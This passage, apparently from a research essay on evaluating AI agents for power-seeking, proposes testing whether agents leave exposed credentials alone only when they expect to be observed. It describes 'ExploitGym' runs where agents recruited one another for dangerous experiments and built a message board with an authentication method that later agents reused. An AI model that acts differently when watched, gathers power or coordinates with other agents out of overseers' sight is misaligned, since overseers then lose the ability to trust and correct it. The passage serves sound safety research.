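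Researchers would need to test restraint separately, because an agent may hold back only while it expects people to respond. They could vary how likely the agent thinks it is that someone is watching or could undo its gains. An agent that leaves the credentials alone whether or not it expects people to respond is a better candidate for lapse than one that does so only when it expects a response. This test is difficult to run well, since a capable agent may see an unguarded server as bait and suspect that it is being tested.

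The tasks would also have to reward planning over weeks or months. An agent gains nothing from power that takes longer to build than its run lasts, so the absence of long campaigns in short tests is only weak evidence that agents wouldn't attempt them given more time. In the ExploitGym runs, an agent's remaining budget already affected its role. Agents near the end of their budgets were usually the ones recruited for dangerous experiments, while a few with a lot left took charge of large projects.

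The test would also have to track what the agents left behind. After 13 July, later agents rediscovered the message board and adopted the method that earlier agents had devised for proving who had written a message. By then, many of the agents that built the board had stopped running.
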